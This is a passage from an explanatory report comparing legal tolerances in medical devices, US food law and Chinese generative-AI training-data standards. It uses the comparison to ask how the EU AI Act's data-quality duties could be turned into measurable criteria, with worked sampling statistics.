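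One approach described in an annex to the 2007 edition was to reduce risks until they were "as low as reasonably practicable". Practicability was both technical and economic, so the maker of a drug infusion pump could reject another safeguard because it would cost too much for the safety it added. The European edition was a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer that followed it was presumed to conform to the directive. It was debatable whether the directive itself allowed manufacturers to weigh cost this way. Its requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" did not mention cost, but a recital said that such requirements should take account of technical and economic considerations compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety.

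The 2012 European edition adopted the stricter reading. It left the main text unchanged and added annexes listing seven "content deviations", points where, on that reading, the standard did not match the directives on medical devices. Under one, manufacturers could not use economic considerations to justify leaving a risk in place. Another was that the standard had allowed manufacturers to disregard negligible risks, although the law required them to reduce every risk as far as possible. Under a third, manufacturers still had to warn users about residual risks but could no longer count the warnings as having reduced them.

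In principle, this gave patients more protection because it removed three reasons for leaving a risk alone, but it also removed the point at which manufacturers could stop reducing risk. An engineer can nearly always think of one more alarm for an infusion pump, but nurses who hear too many alarms start to ignore them, so a manufacturer that took "as far as possible" literally could make its pump more dangerous. The annexes listed what manufacturers could not do but gave no alternative rule for deciding when they had done enough. Outside Europe, the international edition still applied without the annexes, so companies that sold worldwide had to work with two versions of the standard.

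The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021, defines the manufacturer's duty as reducing risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The maker of the pump may now leave out an alarm that would do patients more harm than good. It can't leave one out merely because the alarm is expensive, since the ratio compares the device's benefits to patients with the harm it may cause them and doesn't include the manufacturer's costs.

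The definition is stricter than the 2007 approach, which let manufacturers weigh the cost. It is more lenient than the literal wording only where reducing risk further would leave patients worse off overall. It sets no numerical limit on risk, and the manufacturer still makes the judgement, which an outside assessor reviews for all but the lowest-risk devices. It is hard to tell whether the definition has reduced injuries to patients, because the regulation tightened the rules on clinical evidence and on assessors at the same time.

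Under a similar definition in a dataset standard, the triage company would not have to remove errors in a way that made its data less useful for triage. For example, it could lower its error rate by deleting every record on which the nurses and doctors disagreed, but those records often describe the patients whose urgency is hardest to judge, and a system trained without them might handle such cases badly. The definition would not exempt the company from the €1 million review, because corrected labels make the data more useful and the expense would not count.

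The device dispute is also a warning to those drafting the AI standards, particularly since the risk management draft, prEN 18228, is based partly on ISO 14971. If a standard let providers stop correcting data once it became too expensive, and a court later decided that cost is irrelevant under the Act, providers would be in the same position as device manufacturers in 2012. The Annex Z that the Commission requires in each AI standard should reveal such a gap before anyone relies on the standard, whereas the device annexes did so only five years after the 2007 edition.

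### The problem of standardising "strictly necessary"

Some qualifiers are so hard to turn into criteria that the drafters have left them out. James Davenport of the University of Bath convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for the dataset standard. His June 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, list the parts of Article 10 that the group was covering and one that it was not.

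The missing part was Article 10(5), which allowed providers to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They could do so only where it was "strictly necessary", and only if using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Davenport said this part was left out because it was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee had little earlier work to build on and not enough specific knowledge. He asked how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", and said help would be welcome.

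He did not raise the same question about "to the best extent possible" in Article 10(3), which the standard is supposed to cover. The group has less choice there because that paragraph imposes a duty. If a standard omits a permission, providers are less certain whether they may use it, but if it omits a duty, they get no presumption of conformity on that point and have to argue each case themselves.

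Both phrases are difficult because they depend on alternatives that nobody has tried. The triage company has to show that synthetic data would not have worked before it can claim that it strictly needs patients' ethnic origin to test for bias. It also has to show that its labels are as free of errors as possible, which means showing that another review would not have improved them. A standard cannot list every alternative, but it can specify which ones a provider must try and what result allows the provider to stop. For example, it could require senior doctors to recheck a random sample of labels after each review, and allow the company to stop when the error rate no longer falls.

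For sensitive data, the Act relies on written reasons instead. A provider has to record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same purpose. An inspector can check that the reasons exist and seem plausible, but cannot easily check that they are true. The 2026 amendments moved these rules to a new Article 4a and extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. All of them have to meet the strict necessity test, so many more organisations must now answer Davenport's question.

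## Numerical tolerances: how much error is allowed

A standard could spare the triage company much of this argument by setting a number, for example that at most 1% of the labels may be wrong. Such a number is a tolerance, a stated amount of a defect that the law accepts or that the authority does not act against. A company with 0.9% of its labels wrong would probably face no action in either case, but its legal position would differ. If the law permits 1%, the company has complied. If the law still requires error-free data and the authority has only announced that it will not act below 1%, the company is breaking the law and relying on the authority not to enforce it. The British police's 85 mph threshold also only limited enforcement, and driving at 80 remained an offence.

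US food law has two kinds of limit for poisonous substances that good manufacturing cannot keep out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on such contaminants, the FDA can set a formal tolerance by regulation. If it expects technical changes that would soon make a tolerance outdated, it can instead set an action level, at which it "may" regard the food as adulterated. *Naturally Occurring Food Toxins* mentions a more practical reason to prefer action levels, which is that a formal tolerance requires a long rule-making process. Both limits apply only to contamination that the producer cannot avoid, so producers are not free to contaminate food up to either level.

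### Food defect action levels

The US Code's *Adulterated food* section bans food that contains "any filthy, putrid, or decomposed substance", even if the food is harmless. In *United States v. General Foods Corp* (1978), Judge Munson of the US District Court for the Northern District of New York noted that an expert with the right equipment could find filth in virtually every food on the market, so strict enforcement would ban all processed foods. Congress kept the word "any" but allowed the FDA not to prosecute minor violations. The FDA publishes its defect action levels as a guide to how it uses that discretion.

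The FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook* lists action levels by food. Peanut butter reaches its action level at an average of 30 insect fragments or one rodent hair per 100 grams. The level for wheat flour is 75 insect fragments per 50 grams, and for ground cinnamon it is 400 insect fragments or 11 rodent hairs per 50 grams. For ground oregano it is 1,250 insect fragments per 10 grams, about 400 times as many per gram as for peanut butter.

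The levels differ because they reflect what a well-run producer cannot avoid, and insects are harder to keep out of a dried herb than out of a jar of peanut butter. They do not measure how many insect fragments a person can safely eat. The FDA sets them only for defects that it considers harmless at those levels, and it can act against a harmful product whatever its defect count. The FDA openly takes cost into account, explaining that growing, harvesting or processing raw products with no such defects would be "economically impractical", whereas the AI Act leaves it unclear whether cost limits what is "possible".

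Regulators can also change a level as producers improve. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect Action Levels* section provides for revision when new technology or information appears. *Importance of Sanitation for Stored-Product Pest Management* describes an early grain programme in which federal officials began in January 1955 to seize wheat with 2% or more insect-damaged kernels by weight, and released it only as animal feed. In July 1956 they lowered the limit to 1%, which would have been harder if a statute had fixed the number.

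Producers may treat the action level as a target. A factory that could easily get down to five insect fragments might let the count rise to 29. The FDA warns against this in its handbook and adds that actual averages are much lower than the action levels. Two legal rules support the warning.

Under the first rule, which covers how food is made, producers must keep defects as low as currently feasible, even below the action level. Food from an insanitary plant is unlawful whatever its defect count, so an inspector who finds rats in a peanut butter factory doesn't need to find hairs in the jars to establish a violation.

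The other rule bans blending food that exceeds the action level with food that doesn't. Suppose a factory mixes a tonne of peanut butter containing 60 insect fragments per 100 grams with two tonnes containing 10. The mixture averages about 27, below the action level of 30. Under *Defect action levels* (2015), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, all three tonnes are adulterated regardless of the final count. Without this rule, any producer with enough clean stock could sell a bad lot by diluting it, and consumers would still eat the same total number of insect fragments.

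### What courts do with the numbers

In 1972 the US District Court for the District of North Dakota had to decide what "any" meant for a food that had no action level. The government had prosecuted a North Dakota creamery and its manager, John Schultz, over insect fragments in butter. According to *United States v. Capital City Foods, Inc* (1972), analysts found 28 particles in 4,125 grams of butter, or about three per pound: 12 fly hairs, 11 unidentified insect fragments, two moth scales, two feather barbules and a rabbit hair. They needed a microscope at 30x magnification to see the fly hairs and 470x to identify the particles.

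The government argued that the permitted amount was zero because the FDA had set no level for butter. Judge Van Sickle disagreed, partly because the FDA had written in a notice that March that few foods are free of natural or unavoidable defects. Nobody had shown that the creamery could have kept these particles out. He applied the principle *de minimis non curat lex* (the law does not concern itself with trifles), called the contamination "a trifle, not a matter of concern to the law", and found the defendants not guilty.

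The prosecutors' choice of charge also mattered. They presented evidence that the creamery was dirty, but a government dairy inspector contradicted it, and they conceded that they were not alleging improper operation. If they had proved insanitary conditions and brought the right charge, they would not have needed to count fragments.

General Foods won a similar case six years later, over 1.8 million pounds of frozen green beans containing machinery mould, a harmless mould that grows on food processing equipment. The FDA had set no level for this mould in beans. The court held that the FDA did not have to set one, and that courts may apply a stricter standard than the FDA's level where one exists. But it found the amount of mould trivial, because the evidence did not show that the company could have avoided it.

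The case also showed how much a tolerance depends on the method of counting. The experts compared the beans with the FDA's level for canned pineapple, a mould count of 20%, which means that mould appears in 20% of microscope views. A defence expert calculated that this was equivalent to 200,000 fragments in 500 grams. A government witness who had tested pineapple both ways found that samples with mould counts of about 19% averaged 1,662 fragments. The worst bean sample had 2,146 fragments, so it was either far below the pineapple level or slightly above it, depending on which conversion the judge accepted.

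An enforcement threshold can become almost a permitted level. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), heard by the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, consumer groups and citizens challenged the FDA's action level of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces, in corn. The FDA had set the level without first inviting public comment, arguing that it didn't need to because action levels bound no one. The majority found that the FDA had in fact bound itself. Its own regulation described an action level as the point at which food "will be deemed to be adulterated", and its lawyers conceded that it would be hard to justify prosecuting anyone for corn below 20 parts per billion. The court struck down the level because the FDA had not followed the required comment procedure. Judge Starr dissented on this point because an action level had no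 force of law in later proceedings. The FDA would still have had to prove in court that a shipment was adulterated, and exceeding the level would not have been enough.

The regulation's wording is now weaker, since food at the action level "may be regarded as adulterated". This gives the FDA more discretion but producers less certainty. A numerical tolerance in a harmonised standard under the AI Act would have the opposite effect. Authorities would have to presume that a provider below the limit complied, so the limit would be almost a permitted level, even though the Act contains no number.

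After bad harvests, the FDA had several times made an exception to the ban on blending, letting producers mix contaminated corn with clean corn to bring the aflatoxin level below 20 parts per billion. It admitted that the mixture was legally adulterated. The court in the aflatoxin case held that the FDA could still decline to act, because Congress had left enforcement to its discretion.

### When a small amount counts as zero

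The tolerance in food labelling is more misleading. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, but under US rules the nutrition label lists it as 0 g if a serving contains less than half a gram. Someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each has eaten 2 grams of trans fat, although the label lists 0 g for each serving.

Whether the label shows zero also depends on the serving size. If a snack contains 1.2 grams of trans fat per 100 grams, a 30-gram serving contains 0.36 grams and the label shows zero. A 50-gram serving contains 0.6 grams, so the label has to show some. The FDA has since stopped manufacturers from using partially hydrogenated oils, the main industrial source of trans fat, and this did more to remove trans fat than the labels could.

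Falling below an action level does not entitle a peanut butter maker to advertise "0 insect fragments". This matters for AI because companies often build datasets from other companies' datasets. If a supplier could describe data with 0.4% wrong labels as "free of errors", a buyer could not tell how many errors the data contained and might skip its own checks. Suppliers avoid this problem by reporting the measured rate, even when it is within the tolerance.

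### China's thresholds for training data

China has set numerical tolerances for the data used to train generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that required generated content to be true and accurate. Under the final Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, providers must instead take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, and must improve the quality of training data. As in Europe, the final rules do not state how much error is allowed.

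The numerical limits came from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and they apply to unlawful content rather than factual mistakes. In February 2024 its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) set out how providers should assess their services before filing them with the authorities. The document lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. Content showing any of the first 29 generally counts as "illegal and unhealthy". The other two concern inaccurate or unhelpful output from services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

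A provider had to assess each source before collecting data from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of a source's content was illegal or unhealthy, the provider could not use the source for training. The assembled training data then had to pass two more tests. People had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them had to be free of all 31 risks. The provider also had to check at least 10% of all the data using keywords, software classifiers and similar techniques, and at least 98% of the data checked this way had to pass.

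TC260 kept an absolute requirement alongside these figures, in another clause that told providers to "thoroughly filter out all" illegal and unhealthy information. A provider whose sample contained 150 bad items passed the test even though it had not met this requirement. US food law works in much the same way, since the statute still has the word "any" and the number used in practice is in a separate document.

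The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It still requires sources to meet the 5% limit and clarifies that providers may assess a source by random sampling. Providers must still filter all their training data to remove illegal and unhealthy information, but the standard no longer requires them to filter out "all" such information.

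The 4,000-item test has moved to an appendix that is "for reference". The 96% and 98% figures are unchanged, but they are now the expected results of a suggested assessment method and no longer requirements in themselves. The appendix is stricter in one respect, because it applies the test separately to each type of data. A provider that trains on text and images has to check 4,000 items of each, and clean text can't make up for bad images.

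By contrast, the main text of the new standard requires at least 90% of the model's sampled output to be free of the 31 risks. This tolerance is wider than the one for training data, but the two percentages are not comparable because the test questions are chosen to provoke bad answers.

It is unclear how strictly the authorities enforce these requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the more demanding parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies. Under TC260-003, providers could assess themselves, and a provider that missed a requirement had to explain why and describe how it planned to meet it. The document did not specify what the authorities should do next.

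### What a 4,000-item check can detect

The 4,000-item test is an example of acceptance sampling, in which an inspector judges a whole batch by counting the defects in a random sample. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the 1920s, when checking every part from a production line was too expensive. The method sometimes passes a bad batch or rejects a good one, but the inspector can calculate how often.

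With 4,000 items and a pass rate of 96%, the data pass if the sample contains at most 160 bad items. Let p be the true share of bad items in the whole corpus, meaning the whole collection of training data. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 160 bad items:

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 160

Here C(4000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 4,000 items are bad. If 3.5% of the corpus is bad, the sample will contain 140 bad items on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of about 12. A sample with more than 160 bad items is therefore unusual, and the corpus passes about 96% of the time. The table gives the results for a corpus of a billion items.

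| True share of bad items | Expected in the sample | Chance of passing | Bad items in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% | 30 million |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% | 35 million |
| 4% | 160 | 52% | 40 million |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% | 45 million |
| 5% | 200 | 0.16% | 50 million |

The test distinguishes quite well between 3.5% and 5%. A provider that used only sources just within the 5% limit and did no filtering would almost certainly fail, so meeting the source limit is not enough to pass the final test. To be fairly sure of passing, a provider has to bring the true share down to about 3.5%, somewhat stricter than the official 4%.

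But a corpus that passes can still contain tens of millions of bad items, and a provider that deletes every bad item found in the sample removes at most 160 of them. The size of the corpus hardly affects the chance of passing, because a random sample of 4,000 is about as informative for a billion items as for a million. But the number of bad items allowed by the 96% threshold grows in proportion to the corpus, so as companies train on more data, they can pass with more unlawful content.

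A larger sample would not solve this. With 40,000 items and the same pass rate, a corpus with 4.5% bad items would almost never pass, but one with 3.5% would almost always pass and still contain 35 million. Only a lower tolerance would reduce that number, and even a limit of 0.1% would allow a million bad items. By the 3/n bound, a sample of 4,000 with no bad items could still come from a corpus with about 750,000.

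The table's figures hold only if the people checking the sample recognise every bad item. If they overlook one in five, a corpus with 4.5% bad items looks like one with 3.6%, and its chance of passing rises from 7% to about 92%. Missing one in five is plausible for some of the listed risks. A checker can usually recognise pornography, but is unlikely to know whether a paragraph infringes copyright or discloses a trade secret.

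A provider can also improve its chance of passing by drawing more than one sample, and TC260-003 did not specify how many it could draw. A provider with 4.5% bad items that drew ten separate samples would have about an even chance of getting at least one that passed, and could submit that one. A standard can prevent this by requiring the provider to report every sample it draws, or by letting an outside assessor choose the items.

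### How a corpus can pass without getting better

The automated test covers far more data than the manual one. A 10% sample of a billion-item corpus is 100 million items, so chance has almost no effect on the result. But the test counts only what the software flags, and TC260 listed classifiers as a method both for filtering the training data and for running this test. A provider could delete everything its classifier flags, run the same classifier as the test, and get a 100% pass rate however much the classifier had missed.

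Suppose that 7% of a corpus is bad and the classifier finds half of it. After filtering, about 3.6% of the remaining items are bad. The automated test uses the same classifier, so it finds nothing, and the manual test passes the corpus about 90% of the time. Only the manual test can detect bad items that the filter missed. It would therefore make sense to keep the manual test as a requirement, which the 2025 standard does not do, or to require a different classifier for the automated test.

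The 5% limit for sources has no minimum sample size, and chance affects the result more when the sample is small. If a provider checks only 20 items from a source in which 8% of the content is bad, there is a slightly better than even chance that it will find no more than one bad item and accept the source. The Standardization Administration of China's appendix has assessors review at least 10% of the provider's records of these checks, but this review doesn't correct for samples that were too small.

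Like the American ban on blending, the limit for sources stops a provider from using a bad source by mixing it with cleaner ones. Its effect depends on what counts as a source, which under the standard may be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. For example, a public dataset of a million pages might include 10,000 from one extremist website, nearly all of them unlawful. The website would fail if the provider collected it directly. But whoever compiled the dataset has already mixed the website's pages with cleaner ones, so they add only about one percentage point to the share of bad pages, and the dataset may well pass. Applying the limit to each website inside a dataset would close this gap but require many more checks.

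The percentage also depends on what counts as one item, much as the trans fat figure depends on the serving size. The standard's list of definitions does not include "item". If one paragraph in a 20-paragraph article is unlawful, a provider that counts articles must count the whole article as bad, while a provider that counts paragraphs has only one bad item in 20. A provider close to the limit could pass by dividing its text into smaller pieces, without removing anything.

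Labelled data follow a different rule. When people have labelled a batch of examples to teach a model a task, the provider must check a sample of the batch by hand. It must have the batch relabelled if it finds inaccurate content, and discard it if it finds anything illegal or unhealthy. Rejecting a batch over one bad item can be much stricter than requiring 96%, but only if the sample is large enough to catch that item, and the standard's main text again sets no minimum sample size. A provider that checks ten examples from a batch in which 4% are illegal will miss them all about two times in three, and can then keep the batch.

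The Chinese tests also count all bad items equally toward a 4% tolerance that covers 31 very different risks. A page that promotes terrorism counts the same as one that uses a photograph without permission, so a corpus could pass even if most of its bad items were of the most dangerous kind. In factories, acceptance sampling often has separate limits for critical, major and minor defects, and one critical defect may be enough to reject a batch. The FDA similarly sets action levels only for defects it considers harmless.

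## Zero tolerance defined by a test method

For some hazards, lawmakers allow no amount above zero. No laboratory can confirm zero, however, because every test has a detection limit, the smallest amount it can find. A 100-gram piece of liver containing one part per trillion of a synthetic hormone still holds roughly 200 billion molecules of it. A chemist who finds nothing has shown only that the amount is below the detection limit, so in practice "none" means "none found by this method". The rule therefore tightens whenever instruments improve. If a laboratory buys a machine a thousand times more sensitive, food identical to what passed last year may fail this year.

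### The Delaney Clause and its first exception

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required US manufacturers to show that a new additive was safe before they sold it. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* (2025), Representative James Delaney insisted on an extra provision. Under this Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe at any dose "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960, after Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen.

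The ban applied to substances "found" to cause cancer, so it grew as science advanced. Judge Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, cited a cosmetics trade association's count of four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The American Council on Science and Health (2012), an advocacy group that opposes the clause, argues that more sensitive tests turned "zero tolerance" into a literal zero.

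The clause probably improved protection against new additives, but it's hard to tell by how much, since the 1958 law already required manufacturers to prove safety. The clause offered less protection against old additives. EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws* lists as exempt the substances that experts generally recognised as safe and those that federal agencies had approved before 1958.

In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs in animal feed. Farmers were using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to make livestock grow faster. DES causes cancer, but it passes quickly through an animal's body. Congress allowed the FDA to approve such a drug if it did not harm the animals and an FDA-approved test found "no residue" in their meat, milk or eggs. A residue below the test's detection limit no longer prevented approval.

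Participants in the debate at the time foresaw most of the later trouble. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), an opinion from the US Justice Department, says manufacturers feared that the FDA would keep looking for more sensitive tests and cancel old approvals. Flemming promised not to require a new method "until new scientific developments clearly demonstrate the need". Representative Leonor Sullivan had the opposite worry. The government had already spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market after learning that their skin contained residues of a drug it had considered safe. Her proposal to delete the exception failed. In 1979 the FDA withdrew its approval of DES for livestock, after more sensitive tests had found residues in beef liver.

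Compared with an outright ban, the exception reduced health protection, because people could now eat residues too small for the approved test to find. The size of the reduction depended on the test's sensitivity. Congress had set no minimum, so any drug could meet the "no residue" requirement if the test was weak enough.

### Choosing the test from the risk

A 1987 FDA rule uses cancer risk to set how sensitive a test for drug residues must be. Scientists give a drug to animals, usually in large doses, and extrapolate down to the dose at which an animal's lifetime risk of cancer would be at most one in a million. The FDA converts that dose into a concentration in the human diet, and then into a concentration in each kind of tissue. It also picks a marker, a measurable residue whose concentration has a known relationship to that of the harmful residues. A company seeking approval must supply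 a test that can detect the marker at the corresponding level.

According to FDA (2023), officials calculated a limit of 0.061 parts per billion in the whole diet for carbadox, an antimicrobial drug that farmers add to pig feed. People eat little liver, so the limit for liver was 15 times higher, at 0.915 parts per billion.

At first the FDA also counted a detected residue as "no residue" if it was below the one-in-a-million level. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected this in 1995. It accepted that the FDA could refuse a weak test and didn't have to switch tests whenever a better one became available. But it concluded that the exception no longer applied once an approved test found any residue, however harmless. The FDA therefore changed its definition, as its *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) explains. Under the current text of the Code of Federal Regulations'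 *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), "no residue" means that the marker is below the test's detection limit, which must be no higher than the risk-based level.

This can leave a company worse off for submitting a more sensitive test. Suppose that the risk-based level is 1 part per billion and that two equally dangerous drugs each leave 0.5. One company submits a test that can detect 0.9 parts per billion, and the other submits one that can detect 0.1. Only the first drug counts as leaving "no residue", so farmers who use the second have to wait longer between the last dose and slaughter. The FDA foresaw that some waiting periods might become longer but expected the cost to be very small, and nobody commented on its proposal.

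The 1987 rule did more for health than the 2002 correction because it prevented companies from getting a drug approved with an insensitive test. But the rule works only if the test measures the right substance. In 1998, officials approved a carbadox test that measured QCA, a harmless breakdown product. They believed that the carcinogenic residues disappeared within 72 hours and that QCA lasted longer, so they did not ask for data on how the two were related. Later studies found a carcinogenic residue in pigs' livers 15 days after the last dose. Nobody had worked out how much of the harmful residues might remain at a given level of QCA, so a low QCA reading did not establish that the meat was safe.

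The manufacturer, Phibro, argued that the limit on QCA and a 42-day waiting period were enough to protect consumers. The FDA replied that Phibro's calculation covered only one of the residues of concern. The agency revoked the test in November 2023 and proposed withdrawing the drug, but had not withdrawn it two years later, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Stakeholders Urge FDA to Immediately Withdraw Approvals for Carcinogenic Swine Feed Additive* (2025).

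### No exception for trivial risks

Courts had overlooked a few insect fragments in butter, and in 1986 the FDA tried to apply the same principle to cancer risk. It approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. At the panel's upper estimate, lifetime use of the red dye by all of the roughly 240 million Americans would have caused about 27 cancers.

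Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals and won. Judge Williams agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". Congress had told the FDA to consider exposure and similar factors for other hazards, but had simply barred approval of any dye that causes cancer in animals. The FDA had also argued that a substance with a trivial risk does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, but the court saw this as another way to make the same exception for trivial risks. It said the FDA should ask Congress to change the law if the results were undesirable.

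The ruling improved health very slightly at most, and Williams pointed out that such rulings could do harm. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and carries a risk of one in ten million. The second dye would be legal because Congress had set no zero-risk standard for hazards other than cancer.

### Pesticides and the older substances that stayed

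The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could permit pesticide residues on raw crops if the benefits outweighed the risks, and the same amount could carry over into processed food. But if processing raised the concentration above the limit for the raw crop, as drying grapes into raisins can, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. In 1988 the EPA made an exception for negligible risks, which GAO (1994), Congress's audit office, describes as an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less. *Opening the Door for Carcinogens*, a Los Angeles Times article, objected that the exception gave a "highly politicized" agency broad discretion to allow carcinogens in food.

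The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) ended the exception. The case concerned benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, four pesticides that the EPA had recognised as carcinogens but still allowed in processed food. The immediate effect on health was probably small. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that growers used benomyl on about 40 of California's processed crops, but a farmers' spokesman said the four pesticides were not widely used there for processed food and that alternatives could probably be found. According to GAO, by 1994 the EPA had proposed revoking the limits for processed food but had not revoked those for raw food, so people could still eat the pesticides on fresh produce.

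Whether a pesticide ban protects anyone depends on what farmers use instead. Osteen argued in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that the Delaney Clause could increase risks to health or the environment because it did not let regulators compare a pesticide with its alternatives. Critics made a similar point about older products. Suppose an old fungicide carries a cancer risk of one in 10,000, and a company invents a replacement with a risk of one in ten million. The clause blocks the replacement immediately but leaves the old fungicide in use until the EPA reviews it, so people can end up eating the more dangerous residue.

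This argument is strong where regulators are slow to review old approvals, although the delay is as much to blame as the ban. The history of food dyes gives it some support. In 1960 Congress let manufacturers keep using existing dyes provisionally for two and a half years while the dyes were tested, and officials could extend that period. Three dyes were still on the provisional list when Williams ruled 27 years later.

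In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The EPA now has to find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. This standard permits traces of carcinogens that the clause would have banned from processed food. But the new law also sharply limited the EPA's power to accept risks from residues on raw crops because the pesticides benefited farmers. It also required the agency to consider people's total exposure and the greater sensitivity of children. Protection against pesticides probably increased overall, even though Congress gave up the absolute rule.

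### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to food dyes. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of Red No. 3 for food and medicines taken by mouth. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the agency accepted that the dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats fed a diet containing up to 4% dye. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not get cancer from it. The tumours appear to result from a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive than people.

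The highest dose without the relevant hormonal effect in rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and the FDA estimated that people consume at most 0.25. It described the margin as 210-fold, although dividing these two figures gives about 143. The agency concluded that the dye met the general safety standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", but that the agency had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law".

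By the FDA's assessment, the revocation leaves the risk of cancer more or less unchanged. The decision under the absolute rule was also slow. The FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same kind of tumour, but continued to allow it in food. Manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye in food, and another year for medicines. Any effect on health will depend mostly on which colours they use instead.

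### Listeria in 25 grams

A law can reduce the uncertainty by specifying the sample size. The bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* can kill frail people and unborn babies, and it can grow in a refrigerator. Under a 2005 EU regulation, it must be "not detected in 25 g" in each of five samples from a batch of ready-to-eat food in which it can grow, such as smoked salmon. The laboratory puts each sample in a broth where even a few bacteria multiply until the test can detect them. The detection limit therefore depends mainly on how much food the laboratory tests.

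If the bacteria are spread evenly, the five samples detect them well. Together the samples weigh 125 grams, so if the food has an average of c bacteria per gram, the chance that the samples contain none is e^(−125c). That chance falls to 5% when c is 0.024, or about one bacterium in every 42 grams.

Contamination often comes from one dirty slicer or a short part of a production run, which leaves some packs full of bacteria and others clean. If a share p of the packs is contaminated heavily enough for the test to detect, the chance that five random packs all pass is (1 − p)⁵. A batch with 5% contaminated packs passes 77% of the time, and one with 20% passes 33% of the time. The chance of passing drops to 5% only when about 45% of the packs are contaminated. The test would usually miss 500 contaminated packs in a batch of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of catching such a batch, the producer would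 have to test 59 packs. Makers of injectable drugs, which have to be sterile, face a harder version of this problem and rely mainly on controlling the process.

Before 1 July 2026, the EU criterion "not detected in 25 g" applied only until the food left the producer's control. It now also applies to food on sale, throughout its shelf life, unless the producer has satisfied the authorities that the count will stay at or below 100 bacteria per gram for that whole period.

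The same test is more likely to find bacteria that grow in the refrigerator if it is done later. If a 100-gram pack contains a single bacterium when it leaves the factory, a 25-gram sample has a one-in-four chance of including it. After ten doublings in the refrigerator, the pack contains about 1,000, and a sample will almost certainly include some if they have spread through the pack. People should therefore be better protected, provided that authorities test food in shops. It is too early to tell whether fewer people are becoming ill.

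### How a weak detector makes data look clean

A provider that reports "no known errors" or "no duplicates found" is also reporting the result of a test. Automatic detectors, such as algorithms that find label errors, differ in recall, the share of real errors they find.

Suppose two companies have identical copies of the triage dataset from the earlier example, with 100,000 records and 2,000 wrong labels. One company's detector has 90% recall, and the other's has 30%. For simplicity, assume that staff check everything the detectors flag, so no correct label counts as an error.

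| | 90% recall | 30% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the data | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels found | 1,800 | 600 |
| Error rate the company reports | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Wrong labels left after correction | 200 | 1,400 |

Before correction, the company with the weaker detector finds only a third as many errors, so its data appears cleaner. If a standard allowed at most 1% of known errors, that company would pass without correcting anything, and the other would fail with the same data. After correction, both can report "no known errors", although the company with the weaker detector has seven times as many errors left. It also saves money because its staff have fewer labels to correct.

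Duplicates cause a similar problem. A program that looks for identical records will miss a patient whom the hospital entered twice under different spellings of her name. A looser comparison would find her but would also match some different people with similar records. If one of her records is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the system may give the right answer for her only because it has already been trained on her data. A provider with a weaker duplicate detector can therefore report cleaner data and better test results.

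An authority can estimate a detector's recall by planting errors. If it changes 500 correct labels and the detector finds 150 of them, recall is about 30%. The detector also found 600 real errors, so there are probably about 2,000 in total. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Labels changed at random are often easier to spot than a nurse's plausible misjudgement, so using them would overstate the detector's recall.

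Another method estimates the total by comparing two detectors. If they miss errors independently, the total is roughly the product of their counts divided by the number of errors both found. In the example, the detectors would find about 540 of the same errors, and 1,800 × 600 / 540 gives 2,000. But detectors tend to find the same easy errors. If the stronger one found all 600 that the weaker one did, the formula would give 1,800, leaving out the 200 hardest errors.

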